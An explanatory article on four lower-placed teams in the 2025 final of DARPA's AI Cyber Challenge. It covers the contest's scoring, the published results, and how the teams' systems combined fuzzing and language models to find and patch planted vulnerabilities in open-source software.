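# Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse in the 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

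## The contest, its scoring and the four teams' results

The AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year competition (2023 to 2025) for programs that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran it with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. DARPA calls such programs cyber reasoning systems. The targets were open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Financial systems, utilities and hospitals depend on these projects. DARPA wanted entrants to combine established security tools with large language models (LLMs), AI models that are trained on text and code and can analyse a program, write test inputs for it and propose repairs.

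Forty-two teams entered. Seven got through the August 2024 semifinal and received $2 million each, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Shellphish Submits ARTIPHISHELL to the Final Round* (2025). DARPA announced the results of the final on 8 August 2025 in *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025): Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. Fuzzing Brain, Shellphish, 42-b3yond-6ug and Lacrosse finished fourth to seventh and won no prizes in the final.

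Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the final in *SoK*, with access to the organisers' database and the source code of all seven systems. They also had a stake in the subject, since the co-authors include members of Team Atlanta, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse and staff of Kudu Dynamics, the company that organised the contest. They count 48 scored challenges drawn from 24 software projects, 14 written in C and 10 in Java. The smallest project, the image-metadata library libexif, has about 16,000 lines of code, while the network analyser Wireshark has 4.9 million. The organisers planted 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C code and 23 in Java. Most were new flaws modelled on historical ones, so that an LLM could not recall them from its training data. Some challenges contained no planted flaw, so a system could score on them only by finding a real, previously unknown one.

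The scored round opened on 26 June 2025 and ran for 142.7 hours. Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), teams lost access to their own cloud machines when the round opened, so they could not restart a crashed component or correct a bad setting. The systems could reach the competition server, approved LLM services and whatever they needed to build the software under test, but little else. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for LLM use, and submissions made after a system exhausted either budget would not count. Three unscored exhibition rounds in April, May and June had served as rehearsals.

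### What the systems had to produce

Much of the contest depends on fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to see which make it crash. A fuzzer starts from example inputs, called seeds, and a collection of seeds is a corpus. Many targets are libraries rather than programs that run on their own, so a fuzzer also needs a harness, a small program that passes its input to the code under test. Every scored challenge came with at least one harness, and one project had 55. A C program that reads a few bytes past the end of a buffer often keeps running, so fuzzing also uses sanitizers, which are checkers built into the tested program that catch and report such errors. AddressSanitizer, for example, detects out-of-bounds memory access, while UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer detects certain faults in arithmetic.

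A proof of vulnerability is an input that shows a vulnerability exists by triggering it. The input had to cause a reproducible crash through one of the supplied harnesses, though something other than a sanitizer could report the crash. In practice, these requirements also defined a vulnerability, so a flaw that no harness could reach did not count.

The tasks were 16 full scans and 32 delta scans. In a full scan, the system searched a whole codebase for vulnerabilities. In a delta scan, it also received a code change and had to find the vulnerabilities that the change had introduced or exposed. The faulty code could be older than the change, as in DARPA's example of a change to configuration settings that enables vulnerable code already in the codebase.

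A patch had to compile, preserve the software's tested behaviour and stop every known proof of the vulnerability from working, including proofs from rival teams and the organisers. A patch that fixed only the crash its own system had found could therefore fail. A system could also submit a patch without any proof, a risk that some teams took and others ruled out.

During some challenges the organisers sent out a SARIF report, a warning in a standard format from static analysis, which examines code without running it. The system had to judge whether the warning was true. Of the 13 warnings, eight were true and five were false. A system could also submit a bundle, which links a proof, a patch or a SARIF report concerning the same vulnerability.

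### The four teams

Fuzzing Brain (in full, All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain) is an academic team led from Texas A&M University. Its system, FuzzingBrain, relies more on LLMs than on conventional fuzzing. The architecture is deliberately simple, but it has 23 different LLM strategies, each a standalone script. Zhang and colleagues report that LLMs also wrote over 90% of the system's code.

Shellphish began in 2005 as a hacking collective at UC Santa Barbara and now includes researchers from there, Arizona State University and Purdue University, according to the ACTION AI Institute, whose research contributed to the team's system, Artiphishell. Artiphishell's design is nearly the opposite of FuzzingBrain's. It has 53 components and uses the broadest range of techniques of any finalist. A custom platform starts the components and passes data between them.

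Northwestern University leads the five-university team 42-b3yond-6ug, headed by Xinyu Xing and Yan Chen, according to the university's *Safeguarding Critical Software Infrastructure through Novel AI Systems*. *Two-year Recap*, by a core member under the pseudonym lkmidas (2025), gives the design principle of the team's system, BugBuster, as "Keep It Simple & Stable". The team's earlier system had failed completely on one or two semifinal challenges because of build errors that nobody had tested for. The team therefore favoured techniques it knew would work, using conventional fuzzing with LLMs in supporting roles, though some members would have preferred to try something newer.

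Lacrosse is an industry team based in Minneapolis, with members from the research company Smart Information Flow Technologies. It reworked a cyber reasoning system that was almost ten years old, according to *AIxCC finals*, a preview by the rival team Trail of Bits based on podcast interviews. A central coordinator assigns work to 300 to 500 fuzzing agents, and the system uses LLMs for tasks that require understanding the code, such as describing a crash and planning its repair.

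### How the scoring worked

A team's score was the sum of its scores on the individual challenges. On each challenge a system could earn:

- 2 points for a proof of vulnerability;
- 6 points for a patch;
- 1 point for a correct verdict on a SARIF report;
- for a bundle, half the combined value of its proof and patch if it held both, plus 1 to 3 points if it also linked the right SARIF report. A wrong bundle cost as much as a right one would have earned.

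Proofs, patches and SARIF verdicts were worth less the later a team submitted them. The scoring multiplied their value by 0.5 + (time remaining) / (2 × length of the window), which fell steadily from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline. A bundle's score used the reduced values of the proof and patch inside it.

These rules weighted repair far above discovery. A system that proved a flaw at once got 2 points, or 12 (2 + 6 + 4) if it also patched the flaw and bundled the proof with the patch.

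The accuracy multiplier then scaled the total for the challenge. It was 1 − (1 − r)^4, where r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones combined. Because of the fourth power, the penalty is negligible when r is high but grows quickly as r falls. The loss is 0.01% at r = 0.9, about 6% at 0.5 and about 13% at 0.4.

The scoring penalized inaccurate submissions, which included proofs that did not reproduce, patches that failed to build or fixed nothing, wrong SARIF verdicts and wrong bundles. It also penalized duplicate patches, but not duplicate proofs. This gave every team a reason to work on deduplication, which means recognizing when several crashes or patches concern the same vulnerability. The scoring did not penalize patches that built but failed the functional tests, on the reasoning that developers normally revise a patch after a failed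 test.

The teams' own accounts differ on some of the scoring. lkmidas gives 5 points for a patch. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) correctly gives 6, but it prints the multiplier as 1 − (1 − r)/4 and the bundle score as a flat 1 point before time decay. The second version of the official guide, dated 6 June 2025, gives 6 points for a patch and a multiplier of 1 − (1 − r)⁴.

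Lacrosse earned 1.68 points for discovery, 5.43 for patches, none for SARIF reports and 3.62 for bundles, for a total of 10.73. Three of its seven counted submissions were correct, so r = 3/7 and the multiplier is 1 − (4/7)^4, or about 0.893. Multiplying the two gives 9.59, which matches the published score. The formula that Sheng and colleagues print would give 9.20, so it probably lost an exponent in typesetting.

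The same figures show the effect of the time rule. A patch submitted about a fifth of the way into the window earned 5.43 of 6 points, and a proof submitted about a third of the way in earned 1.68 of 2. The scored proof probably came after the patch because only the last of a set of duplicate proofs scores, and Lacrosse had kept sending proofs of the same flaw.

### The results

The scores below come from the organisers' slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, presented by Andrew Carney, DARPA's manager for the programme. The four category columns show points before the accuracy penalty and the total shows points after it, so the columns add up to slightly more than the total. Zhang and colleagues give the category scores after the penalty, so they list 68.8 patch points for Fuzzing Brain instead of the 77.60 in the slides.

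| Team | Total | Discovery | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Correct submissions (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.76 | 79.71 | 171.10 | 5.99 | 136.38 | 91.27% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.35 | 52.49 | 101.21 | 1.00 | 65.29 | 89.33% |
| Theori | 210.68 | 58.12 | 110.34 | 4.97 | 53.57 | 44.44% |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.70 | 54.81 | 77.60 | 6.52 | 28.28 | 53.77% |
| Shellphish | 135.89 | 47.94 | 54.31 | 8.47 | 25.29 | 94.83% |
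| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.03 | 70.37 | 14.22 | 9.80 | 10.97 | 89.23% |
| Lacrosse | 9.59 | 1.68 | 5.43 | 0.00 | 3.62 | 42.86% |

42-b3yond-6ug came sixth despite scoring 70.37 discovery points, the second-highest total of the seven teams and ahead of two prize winners. It also led the field on SARIF reports. By Zhang and colleagues' submission counts, its system, BugBuster, produced 41 correct proofs, against 43 for the winner, but only three correct patches. Discovery made up two thirds of its points before the penalty, compared with a fifth of Team Atlanta's. Having few patches also meant having few bundles, so the team lost points in both categories. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a software fault in how BugBuster submitted its patches.

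Fuzzing Brain and Shellphish look much closer to each other. Each had 28 correct proofs, and the gap between them lies mainly in patching, with 14 correct patches for Fuzzing Brain and 11 for Shellphish. All 11 of Shellphish's counted patches were correct, whereas Fuzzing Brain's 14 came out of 60. Fuzzing Brain lost 13.5 points, or 8% of its score, for inaccurate submissions. This was more than the loss of under 5% that the formula gives for its overall r, because the multiplier is applied to each challenge separately and the bad submissions were concentrated in a few challenges. All four teams would have finished in the same places without the accuracy penalty.

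Lacrosse had one correct proof, one correct patch and one correct bundle. Its system stopped working early in the round, so its score is very weak evidence of how well its methods find or repair flaws. Zhang and colleagues are similarly cautious about all the low scores, because an outage or a poor submission strategy can produce the same score as a weak technique, and it is often impossible to tell from the logs which was the cause.

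### Why published totals differ

DARPA first announced that the seven systems together had found 54 of 70 planted vulnerabilities (77%) and patched 43 (61%). The organisers later recounted the planted vulnerabilities as 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68% because the numbers found and patched did not change. The older 77% is still quoted. One sentence in DARPA's corrected statement mistakenly presents the 68% as a share of the vulnerabilities found, rather than of all 63 planted. The systems patched 80% of the 54 they found.

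Sources also differ on the number of challenges. The slides give 53, including five that had no harnesses and did not count towards the score. lkmidas and Sheng et al. both give 60.

The teams also found real, previously unknown vulnerabilities that the organisers had not planted, but sources differ on how many. The first announcement reported 18, six in C code and 12 in Java, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 across ten projects, with 12 patched and at least one found by every team. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit, helped to report the findings to the projects. Woeste, who works there, writes in *Hack to the Future* that its engineers reproduced 27 candidate issues. Some of these did not qualify as security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, for example, warn users to expect exceptions of any type when the library processes a document,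 so they do not count an input that merely causes one as a vulnerability. Under the contest's rules, however, a reproducible crash was enough to score.

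## How the four systems looked for vulnerabilities

A proof of vulnerability earned the same points whether it came from a fuzzer or an LLM. FuzzingBrain and Artiphishell used both to produce proofs, while BugBuster and Lacrosse used only fuzzers.

### FuzzingBrain

When a task arrives, FuzzingBrain compiles a separate fuzzer for each combination of harness and sanitizer. Dropbear, an SSH program with 17 harnesses, yields more than 50. The system spreads the fuzzers over about 100 virtual machines so that each worker can handle a single fuzzer.

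Static analysis then lists the functions that the harness can reach and the call paths that lead to them. According to Sheng and colleagues, this typically cuts thousands of functions to a manageable number. In a full scan, LLMs rank the remaining functions by how likely they are to contain a vulnerability. In a delta scan, the system has a better starting point because it can show the model the code change and state that the change introduces a vulnerability.

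The simplest of the system's ten search strategies, which handles delta scans, works like this:

1. The LLM receives the code change, the source code of the harness and advice on the errors that the sanitizer detects.
2. It writes a Python script that creates an input file.
3. The system runs the script and passes the file to the harness. If the harness crashes, the system has a proof.
4. If not, the next prompt contains the harness's output and a summary of the functions and branches that the input exercised, with a few lines of the surrounding code.
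5. After five failed tries, the next model takes over, from a list of five made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The more elaborate strategies request five inputs at a time, work through up to 20 call paths one by one, or prompt for one class of weakness at a time. Each strategy stops after 30 minutes by default.

The failed inputs become seeds for libFuzzer, since an input that almost triggers a flaw may need only a small random change to succeed. LibFuzzer is the default fuzzer of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service for fuzzing open-source software, and the contest used OSS-Fuzz's build format. The strategies produce so many failed inputs that the system deletes any older than ten minutes.

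The approach worked best when the model was told where to look. In a test on 19 delta-scan challenges, Sheng and colleagues ran the system with one model at a time, and six of the eight models produced a proof on 18 of them. GPT-4o, one of the five models used in the final, did so on 12. On full scans, the team found that the search space "remained enormous" even after static analysis had narrowed it. The analysis also struggled with large C programs, where mapping the calls could take over an hour or run out of memory, so the team set a ten-minute limit, after which the analysis returned nothing.

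#### Switching off sanitizers

In one practice round, FuzzingBrain used up its OpenAI credits. The team found it had spent much of the money on harnesses that could not reach the vulnerable code. To save resources in the final, the team switched off UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer for every project, and MemorySanitizer, which detects the use of uninitialised memory, for projects with more than ten harnesses. AddressSanitizer had caught most of the practice flaws, and the team accepted that the system might miss flaws that only the other two sanitizers could report.

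At least one planted flaw was of this kind, a signed integer overflow in the video decoder dav1d that needed UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer. The decision probably made little difference to Fuzzing Brain's result, though. Zhang and colleagues report that several teams ran this sanitizer but only Trail of Bits handled the flaw correctly. Even if Fuzzing Brain had immediately submitted a proof, patch and bundle, it would have gained at most 12 points, and it finished 57 points behind third place. Any flaws that needed MemorySanitizer would add to the points it lost.

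### BugBuster

BugBuster runs three groups of fuzzers, which lkmidas describes, and never asks an LLM for a proof. The largest group uses b3fuzz, the team's own customised fuzzer for C. The second runs the standard OSS-Fuzz setup on C and Java. The third does directed fuzzing on delta scans, steering the fuzzer towards the functions that the code change touches. Program slicing finds the call paths from the harness to those functions, and the fuzzer gathers feedback along them.

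In the first practice round, the slicing failed on a code change written in a newer version of C. The team had to rebuild it on a later release of LLVM, the compiler framework it relied on, and then find a new way to map calls because LLVM had changed how it represents pointers.

Seeds come from two main sources. An LLM agent reads the harness and the codebase and writes Python scripts that generate inputs to maximise coverage, the amount of code the inputs exercise. The team also built a corpus in advance, sorted by file or data type, from inputs that had triggered publicly known vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects. When a project is new to the system, a small LLM agent works out which types its harness accepts.

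At this scale, managing the fuzzers' output became difficult. In the first practice round, b3fuzz stopped halfway because compressing and decompressing the seeds took so long. The team added a component that regularly reduces the seeds to a smaller set with similar coverage, and later had to write a faster algorithm for it. Another component reruns each crash to remove false alarms, then groups crashes that share a location and an error type.

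Running several fuzzers also raises the question of how to divide computing time between them, since each does well on different programs. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BandFuzz*, a paper co-written by the team's leader Xinyu Xing, treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, the standard model of a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. In each round their program:

- picks a fuzzer at random, using weights that favour those with better results so far;
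- gives it the seeds that the other fuzzers have found;
- lets it run, then rewards it for reaching new branches in the code, with more credit for branches that took longer to reach;
- updates the weights.

A fuzzer that starts badly can still be selected, in case it does better later. BandFuzz won an international fuzzing competition. But Zhang and colleagues cite it as an example of the academic techniques that the team simplified for BugBuster, so its published results may not hold for the version that ran in the final.

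### Artiphishell

Artiphishell uses both fuzzing and LLM-written proofs. Its best-known fuzzing component is Grammar Guy, which handles structured inputs such as SQL queries. Random changes usually make such inputs invalid, so the program rejects them before any deeper code runs. Grammar Guy has an LLM write a grammar, a set of rules for generating valid inputs, and then revise it based on which code the inputs have not reached.

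Trail of Bits called this a considerable leap forward in fuzzing. lkmidas was less sure, having heard from teammates who research fuzzing that grammar-based fuzzing had not been very effective. But lkmidas thought it would suit the practice-round flaws that triggered only on particular strings, such as "verysimpleprotocol".

Artiphishell was the only finalist to have LLMs add annotations to the program under test, in the style of the earlier tool IJON. An ordinary fuzzer keeps an input if it reaches new code. Suppose the program is a maze game and the input is a list of moves. Once the fuzzer has exercised the code for every direction, it treats an input that ends one step from the goal the same as one that never leaves the start. An annotation that records the player's position makes the fuzzer also keep inputs that reach new positions.

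Later evidence for the technique is mixed. *AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested LLM-written annotations on Magma, a benchmark of 138 vulnerabilities in nine C and C++ projects. Two members of Shellphish, Wil Gibbs and Yan Shoshitaishvili, co-wrote the paper. Over ten 24-hour runs, the fuzzer AFL++ triggered 38 flaws without annotations and 34 with them. The annotations sped up the discovery of 16 flaws and slowed it for 18.

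Annotations written by people gave similar results, with 37 flaws triggered, so poor writing by the LLM does not seem to be the reason. Annotations draw the fuzzer towards some parts of the program and away from others. With the human-written ones, the fuzzer reached one flaw in the image library LibTIFF about 4 million times before triggering it, then returned to it roughly 60 million more times. The test also favoured the annotations, because they were placed in the functions that contained the flaws, and a contest system would not know which functions those were. The results give little reason to credit the annotations for much of Artiphishell's score, although the test did not include Artiphishell itself.

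On the LLM side, static analysis tools and LLMs propose suspicious places in the code, and a weighted vote ranks these places. One agent then tries to create an input that reaches the suspected flaw, and a second tries to turn that input into a crash. Both agents can use a debugger and see which code an input has executed. When a fuzzer reaches a suspected flaw without triggering it, the second agent can start from that input, and the fuzzers use the agents' failed attempts as seeds.

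### Lacrosse

Every Lacrosse worker runs the same code, can do any job and communicates only with the central scheduler. lkmidas thought this design avoided having to connect many specialised components but made synchronisation harder. The design also left the whole system dependent on one machine.

In Lacrosse, LLMs write some of the fuzzers' initial seeds. Several LLMs also search the code for possible flaws and take a weighted vote on which are real. Lacrosse has no agent that writes proofs of vulnerability, so the candidates that win the vote go straight to patching. If the LLMs found a real flaw that the fuzzers could not trigger, Lacrosse earned no discovery points for it.

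Lacrosse's deduplication was crude, according to Zhang and colleagues, who read the submitted code. It compared hashes, or digital fingerprints, of the inputs, so it treated two different inputs that triggered the same flaw as separate discoveries. The system sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single vulnerability.

### What they found

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' figures. The counts leave out duplicates, and the points are those left after the accuracy penalty.

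| Team | Correct proofs / counted proofs | Discovery points in C | Discovery points in Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 / 35 | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 / 31 | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 / 45 | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Lacrosse | 1 / 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

BugBuster, which relied on large-scale fuzzing, found by far the most vulnerabilities. Fuzzing contributed much less to Fuzzing Brain's results in the practice rounds, where LLM strategies produced nearly all the proofs and libFuzzer only one or two. But Fuzzing Brain used a single fuzzing program with no prebuilt corpus, and its fuzzers did not share seeds. The LLMs were also quick, with most proofs arriving in the first 30 minutes. A fuzzer might have found some of the same flaws hours later, so which method found a flaw first is weak evidence of what fuzzing could have found.

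Sheng and colleagues now think they probably missed some vulnerabilities by not adding other fuzzers, such as AFL++. 42-b3yond-6ug had not believed that an LLM-first system would be effective, but the rival teams' interviews changed team member lkmidas's mind.

Fuzzing Brain scored more in Java than in C, although the organisers had planted fewer flaws in Java. Only Theori, the other team with an LLM-first system, outscored it in Java, with 31.6 points. In C, BugBuster came second to Team Atlanta, which scored 52.6 points. These results suggest that LLM-written inputs help most in Java and that fuzzing is still very strong in C.

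BugBuster is an exception to this pattern, since it outscored Artiphishell in Java without any LLM-written proofs. FuzzingBrain's weakness in C may be partly due to its submitting nothing after the fourth day, because several C projects with many easily fuzzed flaws came in the later part of the round.

### How far plain fuzzing would have got

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues measured how many of the planted flaws ordinary fuzzing could find without LLMs. They ran a fuzzer from Team Atlanta's system on the harnesses that could reach planted flaws, with 16 processor cores per harness for up to six hours. They did this three times and counted a flaw as found if any run triggered it.

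This baseline found 34 of the 63 planted vulnerabilities, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. Java inputs often must meet stricter rules about their content, and the default Java seeds were worse. Many of the Java flaws also make the program hang or run out of memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The organisers deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to trigger. Most of those in Wireshark, the proxy program shadowsocks and the Linux service manager systemd were there to test patching and deduplication.

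The competing systems found 22 planted flaws that the baseline missed, 8 in C and 14 in Java. Zhang and colleagues describe three things that the systems could do and plain fuzzing could not:

- **Use a code change as a clue.** Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in delta scans, where an LLM could read the change and write an input aimed at it. This worked even when the program chose which function to call at run time, which makes the route to the flaw hard to trace.
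- **Produce complicated formats.** Some flaws needed a PDF with an embedded form, or a valid spreadsheet. LLMs could work out the format from the source code.
- **Get past logical conditions.** Some inputs had to match a text pattern, survive decompression or satisfy an arithmetic check. Random changes rarely manage this, and coverage feedback gives little help.

Directed fuzzing was also supposed to help with delta scans. BugBuster and Team Atlanta's system both used it, but neither found a delta-scan flaw that all the systems without it had missed. 42-b3yond-6ug therefore gained little from the work it put into slicing.

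The baseline is only a rough guide to what was possible. It ran on harnesses already known to lead to a flaw and did not have to handle dozens of tasks at once on a live system. However, a longer run, a different fuzzer or a team's private corpus might have found more.

The comparison with plain fuzzing also cannot show which component of a system was responsible for a discovery. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gain over plain fuzzing to LLMs, partly because three of the systems, including FuzzingBrain, consisted mostly of basic fuzzing and LLM components. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not test any team's components separately. It is harder to make for BugBuster, one of six systems that each found at least 7 flaws the baseline missed. BugBuster's LLM-written seeds may have made the difference, but its prebuilt corpus or customised fuzzer could also have done so.

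### How hard the planted flaws were

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the final mostly rewarded covering many projects reliably rather than solving exceptionally hard problems. Several systems missed flaws that plain fuzzing could find, often for simple reasons. One flaw in systemd crashed the program only on the second run of the same input, so a system that checked each crash once would discard a valid proof of the flaw. In shadowsocks, one function contained five separate overflows that differed only by line number, and coarse deduplication merged them.

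The baseline and all seven systems missed seven of the planted flaws. Some were in PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, where a single harness reaches six flaws that cause hangs or exhaust memory. Hangs produce nearly identical crash reports, so deduplication tends to treat them as one. A fuzzer that hits an easy hang also keeps hitting it and never reaches the code behind it. A system could have patched the easy hang and continued searching, but none tried.

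Two more were in curl, a data-transfer tool. One required an input that had gone through a series of bit operations, and the other involved AES encryption and Base64 encoding. LLMs made small errors at each step, which added up.

In *AIxCC curl details*, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, called the flaws planted in curl "all rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools could find them, though he had not looked closely at the other projects. He lists six flaws. Three were null-pointer errors in handlers for made-up protocols, and another copied a web server's header into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. The two unsolved curl flaws do not contradict his view, because he was judging how easy the faults were to spot in the source code, whereas the contest also required an input that triggered them.

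## How the four systems wrote, checked and submitted patches

All seven finalists used much the same patching loop, according to Zhang and colleagues. Some systems first looked for the root cause of a crash. An LLM then wrote a patch from the crash report and any code it requested, and the system rebuilt the program and reran the proof of vulnerability. If the build failed or the program still crashed, the system sent the error back to the LLM for another try. The system then removed duplicate patches, which would have lowered its accuracy multiplier, and submitted the rest.

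A crash report shows where the program failed, which may be far from the mistake that caused the failure. A patch at the crash site can block the input the system used to prove the bug but fail against a rival team's input. The four systems differed most in how thoroughly they tested a patch themselves and how long they waited before submitting it.

The table gives Zhang and colleagues' figures, counted in the same way as those for proofs.

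| Team | Correct / counted patches | Patch points in C | Patch points in Java | Correct / counted bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing Brain | 14 / 60 | 45.3 | 23.5 | 8 / 13 |
| Shellphish | 11 / 11 | 40.5 | 13.8 | 7 / 7 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 3 / 4 | 9.7 | 4.5 | 4 / 4 |
| Lacrosse | 1 / 3 | 4.9 | 0.0 | 1 / 1 |

### FuzzingBrain

FuzzingBrain has 13 patching strategies. Ten start from a proof, and the other three are versions of XPatch, which works without one. The ten all pick suspect functions, have an LLM rewrite them and turn the result into a patch. They differ in how they choose the functions and in what they show the LLM. One strategy for delta scans takes every function that the code change touched, while others add functions that an LLM picks from the crash log. One shows the LLM which path a failed attempt took through the code. Another gives it sample patches for similar flaws,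 along with the analysis the LLM wrote when it was looking for the proof.

Each attempt needs a full rebuild, which often takes minutes, so the system runs three to five copies of each strategy at once. A single machine may run 20 to 30 patching processes for one vulnerability.

XPatch starts once half the time for a task has passed without a proof, when a patch can earn at most 4.5 of its 6 points. In a delta scan, the LLM receives all the changed functions. In a full scan, it rates from 1 to 10 how likely each function the harness can reach is to be faulty, and by default the system keeps the top five, excluding any that score below 7. With no proof to rerun, the system fuzzes the patched program and accepts the patch if nothing crashes. Sheng and colleagues say this lasts 60 seconds, while Zhang and colleagues, who read the submitted code, say 25. Either is a weak test, because a minute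 of fuzzing will rarely show whether a patch has removed a flaw that the system could not trigger in half the task's time.

The system deliberately deduplicated patches loosely, since several different patches might be reasonable attempts at the same flaw. It dropped a patch if it differed from an earlier one by only a few characters, or if it arrived within three seconds of another patch for the same crash location. Otherwise it allowed up to five patches per crash location and up to three XPatches per task.

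#### Why 46 of 60 patches were wrong

After the final, the team found that a Python function call was missing a parameter. This made the patching subprocesses crash without an error message, and the system submitted many patches it had never tested against the known proofs. In a blog post, Sheng and colleagues attribute the system's precision to "rigorous validation", but their paper contradicts this.

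Zhang and colleagues instead emphasise that the wrong patches came in bursts on one or two challenges, and they suspect that the system generated patches in parallel without adequate deduplication. The two accounts are compatible, since the validation fault let bad patches out and loose deduplication would explain why so many went out together. They are not independent, however, because Qingxiao Xu of Fuzzing Brain worked on both papers. The cap of five would not have prevented the bursts, because it applied to each crash location and one flaw can crash a program in several places.

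The fault led directly to the 13.5-point accuracy penalty. It probably lost the team more points than that, because the loop relies on failed tests to show the LLM what to correct. Without those failures, the system could submit a wrong first attempt as its final patch. About three more correct patches would have offset the whole penalty.

### Artiphishell

Artiphishell puts more work into finding the cause of a crash. An LLM agent investigates the crash, and a separate component that uses no LLM ranks the possible causes by a weighted vote over static-analysis warnings, stack traces and patterns seen during fuzzing. Two kinds of patcher then write patches. One is an agent that can search the code and use a debugger. The other uses program analysis to gather what the LLM needs and asks it for a patch in a single request.

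The system tests each patch against up to 20 proofs of the vulnerability, asks an LLM whether the patch fixes the flaw, and fuzzes the patched program for five minutes to look for remaining crashes. It keeps every patch that passes these checks, ranks them by how many proofs they stop, and looks for the smallest set of patches that stops all the known proofs. It waits at least an hour before submitting, in case a new proof changes the choice. It never submits a patch without a proof, according to Trail of Bits.

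DARPA reports that teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, so Shellphish's deliberate wait made it slower than most. But the wait lowered a patch's value only slightly. If a task lasted 24 hours, for example, an extra hour would take off 0.125 points.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Shellphish's perfect patch record partly to the strict filtering and partly to which challenges it happened to patch. Luck could also have played a part, since the record covers only 11 patches. A system with Team Atlanta's patch accuracy of 83.8% would get all 11 right about one time in seven.

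Even if the filters prevented wrong patches, the scoring gave little reward for such caution. For a team with three correct submissions on a challenge, worth 12 points in total, adding one wrong patch would lower the score by about 0.05 points, while a correct patch was worth at least 3. An occasional patch was therefore worth submitting even with a 5% chance of being right. Fuzzing Brain's patches scored more than Shellphish's after the penalty, although three in four were wrong.

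This does not show that the filters held Shellphish back. They could only have done so by rejecting correct patches, and the system may not have written many more correct patches than it submitted. The team's post-mortem lists several system faults, including a wrongly set LLM budget, which could have stopped the system from attempting some repairs.

### BugBuster

BugBuster runs its single patching agent in 16 configurations, which differ in temperature (how random the LLM's output is) and in what the prompt includes, such as stack traces and earlier failed patches. The agent can open code at given lines and look up where a name is defined. lkmidas later thought these tools might have been too few. Rival teams had separate components to gather relevant code for the patcher, and lkmidas's later experiments suggested that this raised the success rate significantly.

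The system checked each patch against all the proofs it had of the flaw but, unlike the other six systems, did not run the project's own tests. A patch that failed those tests scored no points, and the agent had no chance to correct it.

Deduplication gave the team more trouble. In the second practice round, BugBuster often filed one flaw under several crash groups. The team tried the organisers' method of comparing call stacks, and then an LLM, but both sometimes merged flaws with different causes. The team then left the crash groups alone and compared the patches instead. Once an hour, the system tests the patch for each group against the crashes in the other groups. If two groups' patches each stop the other group's crashes, the system treats the groups as one flaw and submits only one patch. Trail of Bits admired the team's "super patches", which each fix several flaws, even ones that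 look unrelated.

The team wrote the components for this cross-testing after the third practice round, when the organisers settled the rules on duplicates. DARPA issued the revised scoring guide on 6 June, 20 days before the scored round opened. According to lkmidas, the components were finished so close to the deadline that they were "a nightmare for testing".

In an open letter, the team analysed the submission bug that lost it most of its patch points in the final. Zhang and colleagues cite the letter but don't explain how the bug worked. The bug may well have been in the late components, since every patch had to pass through them to reach the competition server, but this is an inference. The team had four counted patches against 41 correct proofs, so the result is very weak evidence of how well the patching agent worked.

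Team Atlanta, which won the final, came close to a similar loss. It had written a line of code to stop its system from patching the harnesses, and discovered only hours before the deadline, during integration testing, that this line could have ruined its chances.

#### What if BugBuster's patches had arrived?

A hypothetical calculation from the category points on the organisers' slides gives a sense of how many points may have been lost because of the bug. 42-b3yond-6ug earned 0.36 patch and bundle points per discovery point, compared with about 1.66 for Shellphish and about 3.17 for Trail of Bits.

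- At Shellphish's ratio, 42-b3yond-6ug's 70.37 discovery points would have brought about 117 points for patches and bundles. With its 9.80 SARIF points, its total would have been about 197, enough for fourth place.
- At Trail of Bits' ratio, it would have earned about 223 points for patches and bundles and finished second with about 303.

The team needed a ratio of about 1.86 to beat Theori to third place and $1.5 million. Fuzzing Brain and all three prize winners did better than that, so 42-b3yond-6ug might well have won a prize without the bug. But this calculation assumes that BugBuster could have repaired as large a share of its finds as those teams did, and its agent had fewer tools than some of theirs. It also leaves out any extra accuracy penalty from wrong patches.

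### Lacrosse and patches without proofs

When Lacrosse finds a crash, an LLM describes it, names the class of weakness and suggests which files contain the cause. The patching step uses this description, trying cheaper models first and then more expensive ones if those fail. Failed patches help to refine the description. Lacrosse tests each patch against only one crashing input, so it would not detect that a patch blocks that input but not a slightly different one.

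It holds back any patch written without a proof until 30 minutes before the deadline, when a patch is worth little more than 3 points. One of Lacrosse's three counted patches was correct, but three patches are too few to judge its methods.

Among the prize winners, Theori allowed up to two patches without a proof for every one based on a proof, according to Trail of Bits, while Team Atlanta disabled patching without a proof before the final. Theori and Fuzzing Brain had the least accurate patches of any team, at 32% and 23%, but Zhang and colleagues attribute this to bursts of patches on a few challenges, which may have been unrelated to missing proofs. The most direct evidence is limited to three bundles that linked a patch to a SARIF report without a proof. Only one was correct, and both of Fuzzing Brain's were wrong.

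Sometimes a proof of one flaw was enough for a system to fix others too. Three systems fixed shadowsocks overflows that they had no proof of, although two of them write patches only from proofs. The overflows all repeated the same mistake, and some of the systems recognised the pattern and corrected every instance.

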